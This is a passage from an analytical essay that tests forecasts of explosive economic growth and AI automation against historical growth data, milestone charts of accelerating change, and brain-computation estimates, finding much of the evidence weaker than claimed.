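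This claim is easier to defend than a predicted date, but harder to test, since both a boom and a collapse would fit it. A long period of steady growth would count against it, and the United States has had one, with income per person growing by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman points out that economists have no simple theory of why growth at the technological frontier has been so steady. The steadiness could therefore be temporary, but two centuries of it are still evidence against the claim.

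### From explosive output to automation

None of these curves contains any information about machines, so the case for automation depends on what could make growth accelerate again.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that labour, capital and technology all used to increase when output did. A better harvest fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Because of the demographic transition, the shift to small families as countries became richer, extra output no longer produces more workers, though it still pays for more factories and research. Kremer's fuller model has a similar turning point. Population cannot adjust instantly, so incomes gradually rise until people are rich enough to have fewer children.

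If machines could replace workers, extra output could again buy extra labour. Open Philanthropy describes this loop as running from capital to output and back to capital. Machines that could do research would also restore the loop between people and ideas. *1960* (Alexander 2019), an essay about von Foerster's equation, describes AI as a possible way to convert money into researchers. The Industrial Revolution had only partly made up for slower population growth, because its machines could do physical work but not produce ideas.

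For automation to cause explosive growth, machines would have to do every task that growth depends on, such as research, mining and building more machines. If one essential step still needed people, the number of people available would limit the rest. Explosive growth would not necessarily require complete automation, though, since machines might run the laboratories and factories while people still nursed the sick.

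Replacing people might also fail to produce an explosion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasters who predict one have more or less assumed it, because the result depends on a "knife-edge" assumption. Once labour drops out of the equation, output depends only on things the economy can accumulate. Growth eventually slows if doubling them slightly less than doubles output, but explodes if doubling them slightly more than doubles it.

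Roodman partly answers the objection by counting technology among the things an economy can accumulate. Doubling machines and labour roughly doubles output, and better technology raises it further, so the total effect can be well above the threshold. In his main example, fixed natural resources have a 10% weight in production, and growth still explodes unless each doubling of technology makes research spending about 500 times less productive. American data since 1930 suggest a factor of about 8, so research could get harder much faster than it has and growth would still explode.

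However, that margin depends heavily on the 10% weight given to fixed resources. By the same formula, a factor of 8 would be just enough to prevent the explosion if the weight were 25%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an automated economy would depend on things nobody can make more of, such as land and minerals.

Extrapolating the historical curve to 2047 assumes that higher output still speeds up growth as much as it did when it led to a larger population. Higher output no longer has that effect on population, so machines would have to make up the difference. Using 2047 as a forecast of automation is therefore circular, because the date already depends on automation happening. If growth did follow the curve, it would pass 30% a year in about 2041, and machines would have to be replacing people on a very large scale by then. Estimates of output since 10,000 BCE don't indicate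 whether machines will be able to do so.

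## Is the historical record good enough to support that extrapolation?

The historical record shows that the world economy grows far faster now than it did a thousand years ago, but not whether growth was already speeding up before about 1500. The case for one smooth curve depends on that earlier acceleration. If growth instead jumped once or twice and otherwise stayed roughly constant, there is no smooth curve to extend to 2047.

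### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but asks whether that speed-up continued an older trend.

The two views imply different growth rates before the Industrial Revolution. By the estimates Kremer used, world population rose from about 170 million in the year 1 to 610 million in 1700. If growth depends on size, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 3.6 over that period if the scale effect B is 1, or by a factor of two if B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate. If growth came in jumps, the rate should have fluctuated around the same level until the Industrial Revolution began. A doubling of the growth rate over seventeen centuries of plagues and wars would be hard to detect even with good data.

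Garfinkel fitted the equation

population growth rate = a × population<sup>B</sup>

to estimates starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time. B did not come out reliably above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer intervals more weight made B clearly positive, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

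Including later data makes B positive, but that doesn't help to choose between the two views. Garfinkel imagines a history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Fitting the equation to this history would give a B well above zero, even though growth accelerated only once, in a single jump. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 has the same weakness because it comes from the whole record up to 2019.

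Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's critique tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, even though any B above zero makes the curve reach infinity eventually. Garfinkel called this criticism "completely valid". Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of random shocks, without which it is hard to say how well any curve fits.

Roodman is right about the threshold, but Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the evidence. His range for the data up to 1700 includes both zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, and 0.4, which would mean an eventual explosion. Those data therefore support neither view, and a better model of shocks can't supply the missing information. Roodman conceded that growth may be best seen as episodic, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

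Garfinkel leans towards jumps for reasons that don't depend on population estimates. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, and fossil fuels removed that limit. The revolution also began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people means more inventions.

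The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion that followed. He pointed out that a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought the data since 1500, the best available, clearly show continuous acceleration. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries could look the same, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted population for reasons that had little to do with how large it already was. He regards the two views as about equally plausible until better data exist.

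### How scholars produce the old figures

Researchers estimate ancient world output by multiplying population by average income. For population, Kremer and Roodman both rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, published with Richard Jones in 1978. For income, most researchers use the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for populations before 1500. Studies that appear to confirm one another therefore often use the same numbers.

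The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined where those numbers came from and concludes, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), that for most countries before 1500 they are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cited a 1783 count of houses and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they gave populations back to 400 BCE. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900, and they gave 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.

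Even their rounding makes population growth uncertain. They put Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. But they rounded the two figures by different rules, so the increase before rounding could be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

More research does not always settle such questions. In the early twentieth century, estimates of how many people lived in North America north of Mexico before Europeans arrived ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million. Guinnane reports that later work has narrowed the range to 1.2 million to 6.1 million, but the highest estimate is still about five times the lowest.

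Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries. Errors for individual countries could partly cancel out in a world total, but this is less likely when many of them come from the same assumptions. McEvedy and Jones also adjusted the world total itself. They defended a low figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted the exponential curve that, they wrote, everyone agreed best described population growth.

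That choice greatly affects the argument about acceleration. The table keeps Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 610 million in 1700, and changes only the population in the year 1.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (the atlas) | 0.038% | 0.075% |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.051% |
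| 340 million (twice as many) | 0.044% | 0.034% |

The growth rate doubles after the year 1 if the atlas's population figure for that year is right, but falls if the population was twice as large. At about 294 million people, the rate would have been constant for all 11,700 years. The database from which Roodman takes his margins of error allows 75% either way for the year 1, so the population could have been as high as about 298 million. Christiano provisionally accepted that errors of this size could eliminate the evidence for acceleration in the period.

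Incomes are a further problem because Maddison's estimates cover only a few dates before 1820, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The income series therefore has the same shape as the population series between those dates, including any acceleration that McEvedy and Jones put there. The assumption also gets at least one well-known episode wrong. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, simply because population fell.

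The economist Brad De Long instead took the relationship between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War and applied it to the distant past. He estimates that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453.

Roodman tested whether such errors affect his forecast. Scaling the old figures down, by almost two-thirds for the earliest, moved the median date of the explosion from 2047 to 2050, and scaling them up by similar factors moved it to 2043. An error that runs in the same direction throughout therefore changes the date by only a few years. But this test can't show that growth accelerated smoothly, because it leaves the Industrial Revolution in the data and doesn't change one old figure relative to its neighbours in the way the table does.

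Archaeology offers some evidence that doesn't come from the atlas. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes a study of more than 13,500 dates that found large population swings across many regions. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than North American foragers of the same period. This finding is a problem for both the smooth curve and the view that farming immediately raised growth.

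One weakness of radiocarbon data is that people who change how they live may also leave different remains. Garfinkel puts the chance that the data are useless for this question at about one in three.

### Hanson's growth modes

Even if growth came in jumps, another jump could follow. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides history into growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. It uses 54 estimates of world output, most of them De Long's, covering two million years.

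In its simplest form, his model is a sum:

output = hunting + farming + industry

Each part grows at its own constant rate. Farming starts out too small to notice but grows faster than hunting and eventually overtakes it, as industry later overtakes farming. Hanson chose the starting sizes and growth rates that brought the total closest to the estimates. He measured the gaps in logarithms so that the same percentage error counted equally for ancient and modern estimates.

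A plain sum makes the Industrial Revolution too abrupt, so Hanson had to add a fourth part that he could not easily interpret. His preferred version instead combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land, and at 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming and helped it.

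| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred version | Becomes the largest part, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions had an average error under 2%, compared with 10% for the best simple curve that goes to infinity. But both have eight adjustable numbers, several more than the simple curve, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

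To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In the preferred version, output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson also used a factor from biology. The brains of the largest-brained animals had doubled in size every 34 million years, about 152 times slower than output doubled under hunting, and dividing by that factor gives 2.1 weeks.

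The close agreement between these three results is not very impressive. Only two of them come from changes in the human economy, and the other compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. The plain sum, fitted to the same data, gives results from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson posted in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years.

The timing is weaker still, because there are only two past transitions and several ways to measure them, which give different dates. Hanson first supposed that industry would multiply output by as much as hunting or farming had before giving way to the next mode. In the preferred version, that mode should then have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he wrote. Comparing industry with the growth of brains gives 2072, and counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

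Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold.

The preferred version has also predicted recent growth poorly. It has farming and industry contributing equally in 2020, so growth that year should be the average of their two rates, or about 5.5%. Roodman's data show 2.9% in 2019. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products that may add about 0.7 percentage points a year, but that explains only part of the gap. The world economy has never reached the 6.3-year doubling time from which the forecast of a new mode starts.

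Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause of the next growth mode. His curves, like Roodman's, don't identify a cause. They support a forecast of complete automation only in that it is one of the few changes that might be large enough to produce the growth they project.

### Does the slowdown since 1960 refute acceleration?

AI Impacts calculated in *Historical economic growth trends* that extrapolating growth between 1300 and 1950 would give an infinite economy in the late twentieth century. Instead, growth stopped accelerating and then slowed, which refutes any claim that growth always rises with output.

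The record is still consistent with a narrower claim that growth accelerates as long as extra output leads to extra people. The shift to smaller families broke that link around the time growth stopped following the curve. AI Impacts notes that an economy dependent on human population could hardly double much faster than every ten to twenty years without radical changes in fertility. The slowdown fits the narrower claim, but it doesn't count as a successful prediction because Kremer published his model three decades after population growth peaked.

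Machines could make labour grow with output again, but more labour would not necessarily produce ideas faster. The world had about seven times as many people in 2019 as in 1820, so in Kremer's simplest model technology should have been improving about seven times as fast. But American income per person kept growing at a steady 1.7% a year. The extra people may only have offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

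Other evidence suggests that productivity does not even grow exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reached the same conclusion with a different statistical method, even when the analysis started from the assumption that additive growth was unlikely. For the distant past, Philippon's model suggests that productivity followed straight lines with occasional changes in slope, which looks more like a few jumps than smooth acceleration.

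If that is right, smaller families do not fully explain the slowdown. Machines that could do people's work would still add labour, so output could grow much faster. Productivity would grow faster only if the machines also increased the amount it gains each year, as new technologies may have done at the earlier changes in slope.

### What is left without the old figures

We can show that growth used to be much slower without any ancient data. If the world economy had grown by 1% a year for the past two thousand years, it would have grown about 440-million-fold. Output of $73.6 trillion in 2019 would then imply about $170,000 in the year 19, enough to support some 420 people at Roodman's subsistence income of $400 a head. Growth must therefore have averaged far less than 1% for most of that time, and it must have risen at least once.

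Growth has not been constant, and that is enough to answer the objection that explosive growth would break a pattern of constant growth. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky adds that the theoretical case for an explosion under complete automation doesn't depend on the old figures, though he concedes that it would be somewhat weaker without a historical pattern to support it.

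Davidson similarly argues that it would be overconfident to rule out another large rise in growth, because growth has risen a great deal in the past for reasons nobody fully understands. Garfinkel goes further and thinks someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should give better than even odds to at least one more jump. But two jumps are very little evidence, and those odds cover a jump at any time in the future, however distant.

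Without the figures before 1500, the record no longer supports the date of 2047. The remaining data cover about four and a half centuries in which growth mostly rose and six decades in which it mostly slowed. Any date a forecaster got by fitting a curve to those years would depend largely on how much weight they gave the slowdown.

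## Do biological, economic and technological trends converge on the same date?

Some writers argue that doubts about any one curve matter less because the evolution of life, economic growth and technological progress have all been speeding up, and all point to some radical change in this century. The dates agree less well than this convergence argument implies, since calculations of this kind have given 1921, 1981, 2004, 2029 and 2047, among others. The few that nearly coincide come from data selected in similar ways, and most of the people who calculated them were not predicting complete automation.

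### Meyer's four dates and Kurzweil's chart

François Meyer proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration in 1947. According to Roodman, Meyer's evidence from human history was four dates when development seemed to surge: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones would total about 430 years, and the surges would converge around 2180. Three gaps are too few to establish a rule, though. If the third surge were the printing press, in about 1450, the second gap would be half as long as the first and the third only 15% as long as the second.

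Meyer explained the acceleration using Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman dismisses as pseudoscience. By 1974 Meyer was describing the upheavals of the time as the crest of a wave that had started with the origin of life. That claim is about an exceptional period in history and includes no forecast about work.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which argues that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the means for the next. DNA made brains possible, and brains made technology. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns, and he estimates that the rate of technical innovation now doubles every decade. If the 1990s count as ten years of progress, then the 1980s count as five and the 2000s as 20. On this measure, the whole twentieth century counts as about 20 years of progress and the twenty-first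 as about 20,000.

His evidence includes a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. The first gap, from the origin of life to complex cells, lasted two billion years, and the last, from the personal computer to the Web, lasted 14 years. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change, and the points fall close to a straight line.

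Kurzweil puts the Singularity in 2045. He bases that date mainly on a separate forecast of computing power, not on this chart. He defines the Singularity as a period in which people merge with their technology and change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth would remain finite but look almost vertical to anyone who had not merged.

He gives an earlier date for machines doing what people do. In 2005 he expected computers to be indistinguishable from people in conversation by the end of the 2020s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports a bolder claim he has made since, that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029. This comes close to complete automation, though it leaves out the cost. He bases it on hardware and models of the brain, not on the milestones.

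### Snooks, Panov and Korotayev

The convergence argument also has supporters in big history, which treats the universe, life and human society as one continuous story. The Russian big historian Akop Nazaretyan wrote that Kurzweil, the Australian economist Graeme Snooks and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently reached nearly the same result, that the intervals between major transitions would shrink to nothing around the middle of this century.

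Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, checked this claim and found it wrong about Snooks, Kurzweil and Panov. Snooks had studied the intervals but never calculated an end date. Kurzweil had not extended the chart mathematically either. Panov had calculated a date, but it was 2004.

Panov's list has 20 transitions, from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov looked for a constant factor by which each interval was shorter than the one before. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) gives that factor as 2.67. At that rate, all the intervals after one of 100 years would add up to only 60 years, so the series has to end. Panov did not conclude that machines would take over in 2004, and soon began to study why scientific and technical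 growth was slowing down.

Korotayev then did the calculation that Kurzweil had left undone. He took 27 milestones from another of Kurzweil's charts, running from the first stars of the Milky Way to the Internet, and turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years became 0.02 milestones a year. He searched for the end date that brought the rates closest to a simple curve. The best date was 2029, with the formula

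milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (years left)

The same treatment of Panov's list gave an end date of 2027 and a value of 1.886 instead of 2.054. If we round both values to 2, the formula implies a rate of one major change per century at 200 years before the end date, one per thousand years at 2,000 years before it, and one per billion years at two billion years before it.

Korotayev's curve differs from the one in Kurzweil's law. A rate that doubles every ten years grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. On Korotayev's curve, the rate in 2005 would double in 12 years, then again in six, then in three. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling therefore describes 2005 fairly well, but it cannot describe the past. If the rate had always doubled every decade and milestones were five years apart in 2000, they would have been about five million years apart in 1800.

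Korotayev thinks the end date marks roughly where the old pattern stops and a long slowdown begins, so he doesn't expect progress to become much faster. World population left its curve in the early 1970s, several decades before the curve would have become infinite, and he believes that development in general has started to slow as well. Kurzweil expects the same milestones to keep coming faster, because he thinks machine intelligence will take over once change is too fast for people to follow. His forecast is then circular in the same way as one based on Roodman's curve, because the trend depends on AI to continue.

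### Would a chart drawn in 1500 have pointed to 1500?

A straight line on this kind of chart is easy to produce. If four events of any kind happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago, the gaps after the first three are 900, 90 and 9 years. Each gap is 90% of the time between the event and the present. Both the gap and the time before the present shrink tenfold from one event to the next, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes.

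A real list gives much the same result. The table lists six consecutive milestones from the list that Korotayev analysed, with their distances in time counting back first from 2000 and then from 1500. The line is straight if the gap between each milestone and the next is about the same share of the time back to the earlier one.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap as a share of that time | Years before 1500 | Gap as a share of that time |
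|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | 43% | 18,700 | 44% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 55% | 10,500 | 58% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 50% | 4,407 | 56% |
| Greek city states, Buddha | 2,437 | 41% | 1,937 | 51% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 63% | 940 | 96% |
| Printing press, New World | 539 | 58% | 39 | none yet |

Somebody drawing the chart in 1500 would have seen a fairly straight line leading to 1500, with the printing press and Columbus as the latest signs of acceleration. Kevin Kelly makes the same point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, imagining Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that "singularity" refers to the edge of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. This clarifies what he expects to happen but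 doesn't explain why the line should lead to our century rather than to whichever year somebody draws it in.

The pattern probably comes in part from how people choose milestones. On the list that Korotayev took from Kurzweil, every entry after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs concerns apes or people. A recent event can qualify even if it matters only to some members of one species, while an event a billion years ago must have changed all life on Earth. Panov, for example, treats the end of the communist bloc as a milestone equal to the poisoning of early life by oxygen.

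The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who compiled the list in the table, suggests in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that fading memory might be enough to produce the whole pattern, since we know more about recent events and care more about them. After a woman told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

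Technology surely changes faster now than it did fifty thousand years ago. But a chart that would have looked much the same if it had been drawn in 1500 cannot show how much faster, or when the acceleration will end.

Korotayev's method is less open to this objection because it searches for the end date instead of assuming that it is now. However, only the latest milestones have much influence on the result. For an event a million years ago, moving the end date by a century changes the time left by 0.01%. The later milestones also disagree among themselves. With his constant of 2.054, the gap after each one implies an end date of its own:

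| Milestone | Years to the next one | End date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Greek city states, about 440 BCE | 997 | 1611 |
| Zero and decimals, 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Printing press, 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution, 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| Nuclear energy and DNA, 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

The fitted date of 2029 is mostly a compromise between the dates in the last three rows. Choosing the personal computer, in about 1975, as the next milestone after 1950 would change the bottom row from 2042 to 2001.

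### How independent are the lists?

Kurzweil answered the charge that he picked convenient events by combining fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists all followed the same line. They overlapped and disagreed about dates, but he argued that this only made the line thicker.

Modis recognised Kurzweil's data as his own. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that he had collected fourteen lists, only twelve of them independent. One of the other two came without dates, so he added them himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The twelve included an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average that Modis had made of thirteen of the others.

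The table Modis published in 2012 also appears to have two labels swapped by mistake. It dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000, while Korotayev dates them the other way round. The chart is the same either way, because it depends only on the dates.

Averaging twelve independent lists reduces random errors, such as one author dating the first stone tools a little too early, but it cannot remove a bias that every list shares. These lists could share one because all of them come from people looking back from the late twentieth century.

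Korotayev had his own doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because the two men had worked separately, one in Geneva and one in Moscow, shared no sources, and produced quite different lists that led to almost the same equation. This is a better answer than Kurzweil's because it rules out the possibility that one man copied the other's list.

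The similarity of the equations is less surprising than it looks, though. The constant in the formula is 2 if each milestone is half as far from the end date as the one before, and 1.5 if each is a third as far. Constants of 2.054 and 1.886 therefore mean that Modis and Panov divided the past about equally finely, which could just reflect how many events fit comfortably into a list.

The close fit is not strong evidence either. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999 for both lists, where 1 would be perfect. But the rates range over about eight powers of ten, so even large errors barely lower R². If 27 dates fell at random, with about three in each power of ten, R² would typically still be about 0.97. The real lists are more regular than that, but most of the high R² comes from the wide range of rates.

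### One set of milestones, two forecasts

Modis accepts that the milestones have been coming faster, but argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth that at first looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply in the middle and then levels off at a ceiling.

Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his 28 milestones, the last of which is the Internet in 1995. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and then one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next three in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The S-curve fitted the past slightly better, but he considers that a weak argument for it because the data are so crude.

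The exponential forecast has failed, since changes as important as nuclear energy did not occur every six days in 2022. The S-curve is harder to judge. If the next milestone was the spread of AI chatbots after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 27 years after the Internet, compared with 14 years in the exponential forecast and 38 in the S-curve. Whether chatbots belong on the list is a matter of opinion, and any forecast of this kind is hard to test for the same reason.

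The early part of an S-curve also gives very little information about its ceiling. Modis fitted one to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion people, but fitting one to population since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1,750 billion, to be reached in about 2700. So growth may have to level off somewhere, but that doesn't rule out a great deal more growth first.

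### When does agreement between trends add evidence?

Korotayev is most struck by the match with von Foerster's population formula, whose end date of late 2026 is close to 2027 and 2029. He concedes that much of this must be coincidence. He also mentions calculations that gave other dates. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams tried two versions, in 1976 the physicist Rein Taagepera used world output, and in 2001 the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko used another list of transitions.

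| End date | What the calculation used | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 or 2025 | Human history | Adams |
| 1981 | Grinchenko's list | Grinchenko |
| 2004 | Panov's list | Panov |
| 2005 | World output | Taagepera |
| about 2022 | Modis's list | Modis, exponential version |
| 2026 | World population | Von Foerster and colleagues |
| 2027 | Panov's list | Korotayev |
| 2029 | Modis's list | Korotayev |
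| 2045 | Computing power | Kurzweil |
| 2047 | World output | Roodman |

The dates can support a good case for or against convergence, depending on whether one selects the three from 2026 to 2029 or 1981, 2004 and 2047. The fitting method affects the result more than the list of milestones does. Panov's milestones give dates 23 years apart, 2004 and 2027, when different people do the fitting, whereas Korotayev's results for two different lists are only two years apart. World output gives dates 42 years apart.

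Agreement between the trends would be better evidence if people had named the trends and the method before seeing the results. Here they made the comparison afterwards, and nobody knows how many other trends they tried, or would have mentioned if those trends had given closer dates.

Shared inputs weaken the case further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start by giving radical change a 10% chance, and that a trend is twice as likely to point to this century if such change is coming as if it is not. Three independent trends pointing to this century would raise the chance to 47%. If all three were the same trend measured in different ways, the chance would rise only to 18%.

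Population and output are nearly the same trend, because the ancient output figures come mostly from population estimates. Milestones such as agriculture and the industrial revolution are also among the main reasons population grew. Korotayev himself regards population growth and the pace of development as two aspects of one process.

If he is right, population and milestones should count as a single piece of evidence. They should also slow down together, and population growth has already slowed. If he is wrong and the two have little to do with each other, we can't infer anything about one from the end date of the other. Either way, the match between them doesn't make an explosion more likely.

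The dates are also for different events, none of which is complete automation. Von Foerster's date is for an infinite population, Roodman's is for infinite output, and Kurzweil's is for people merging with machines.

### Karnofsky's case for a decisive century

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, combined trends more carefully in a series of essays from 2021. *Forecasting transformative AI* is about AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. This milestone falls short of complete automation, since many jobs have nothing to do with research.

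To argue that the century could be decisive, he adds two estimates. If such AI arrives, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that people will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he puts the chance that whatever replaces them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy at 50% or more. Multiplying two-thirds by a half and a half again gives about 17%, near the bottom of the 15% to 30% range he defends.

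Karnofsky starts from the common reaction that such claims are too wild to believe, and asks how much evidence they need. He doesn't look for a date on which several trends converge. He uses growth history mainly to answer the objection that the world never changes so fast, and explicitly avoids treating Roodman's curve as his main forecast. The flaws in the ancient figures therefore weaken his argument much less than they weaken the 2047 forecast.

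A second argument uses almost no information about AI itself. If people had been trying to build human-level AI for thousands of years without success, we would not expect them to succeed in the next few decades. But the field is usually dated from 1956, so the coming decades will add substantially to the total effort so far. An Open Philanthropy report used this reasoning to estimate the probability of human-level AI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky also cites Muehlhauser's finding that later writers exaggerated the early hype about AI, and elsewhere in the series he draws on comparisons with the brain and surveys of AI researchers.

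These strands are more independent of one another than the milestone lists are. For example, estimates of output in ancient Egypt have no bearing on how long people have worked on AI. Still, some strands share inputs. Karnofsky supports the idea that this century is unusual partly with growth history, which the economic strand also uses, noting that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Trends in computing power are used in both the measure of effort and the comparison with the brain, and the researchers who answer surveys know about those trends too.

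These lines of evidence also come from a small group of colleagues. Karnofsky says his own organisation produced the work on past effort, economic growth and earlier forecasts. Roodman thanks both Karnofsky and Davidson for comments on the growth model. Colleagues who read one another's drafts are less likely than outsiders to challenge an assumption they all share, though this doesn't make any of the reports wrong.

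We can estimate how much this matters. Moving from the effort-based report's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 requires the rest of the evidence to be about 6.7 times as likely if such AI is coming by then as if it is not. Suppose brain comparisons and surveys contribute equally, each by a factor of about 2.6. If the survey answers mostly repeat what researchers have concluded from computing trends, only one factor should count, and the 50% falls to about 28%.

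## How is a date for automation derived from the brain and from computing power?

Forecasters estimate how much computing it would take to match a human brain, then extend past trends to find when somebody could afford that much. Their hardware forecasts have held up well. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a computer as powerful as a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was nearly right. Dates for machines that can do people's work have been much less stable. The median date from one family of models moved from 2053 to 2043 and then to about 2030 within five years, largely because forecasters changed their estimates of how fast algorithms improve and how much computing such machines would need. The 2030 date covers only mental work, and complete automation also needs robots.

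### From the retina to a $1,000 brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robots already had programs that did similar work. The calculation has three steps:

- The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
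- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10<sup>9</sup>, instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The result also depends on the factor used to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) used the same figure for the retina but multiplied it by 10,000, which made its estimate of the brain's computing power a tenth as large.

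Moravec checked the 1998 estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, did the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and the 1993 estimate would have made it about a third, which is also hard to rule out.

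The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the target. Moravec assumed that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were cheaper, so he estimated when the necessary computing power would cost $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the war and was doubling every year by the late 1990s, which put the date in the 2020s.

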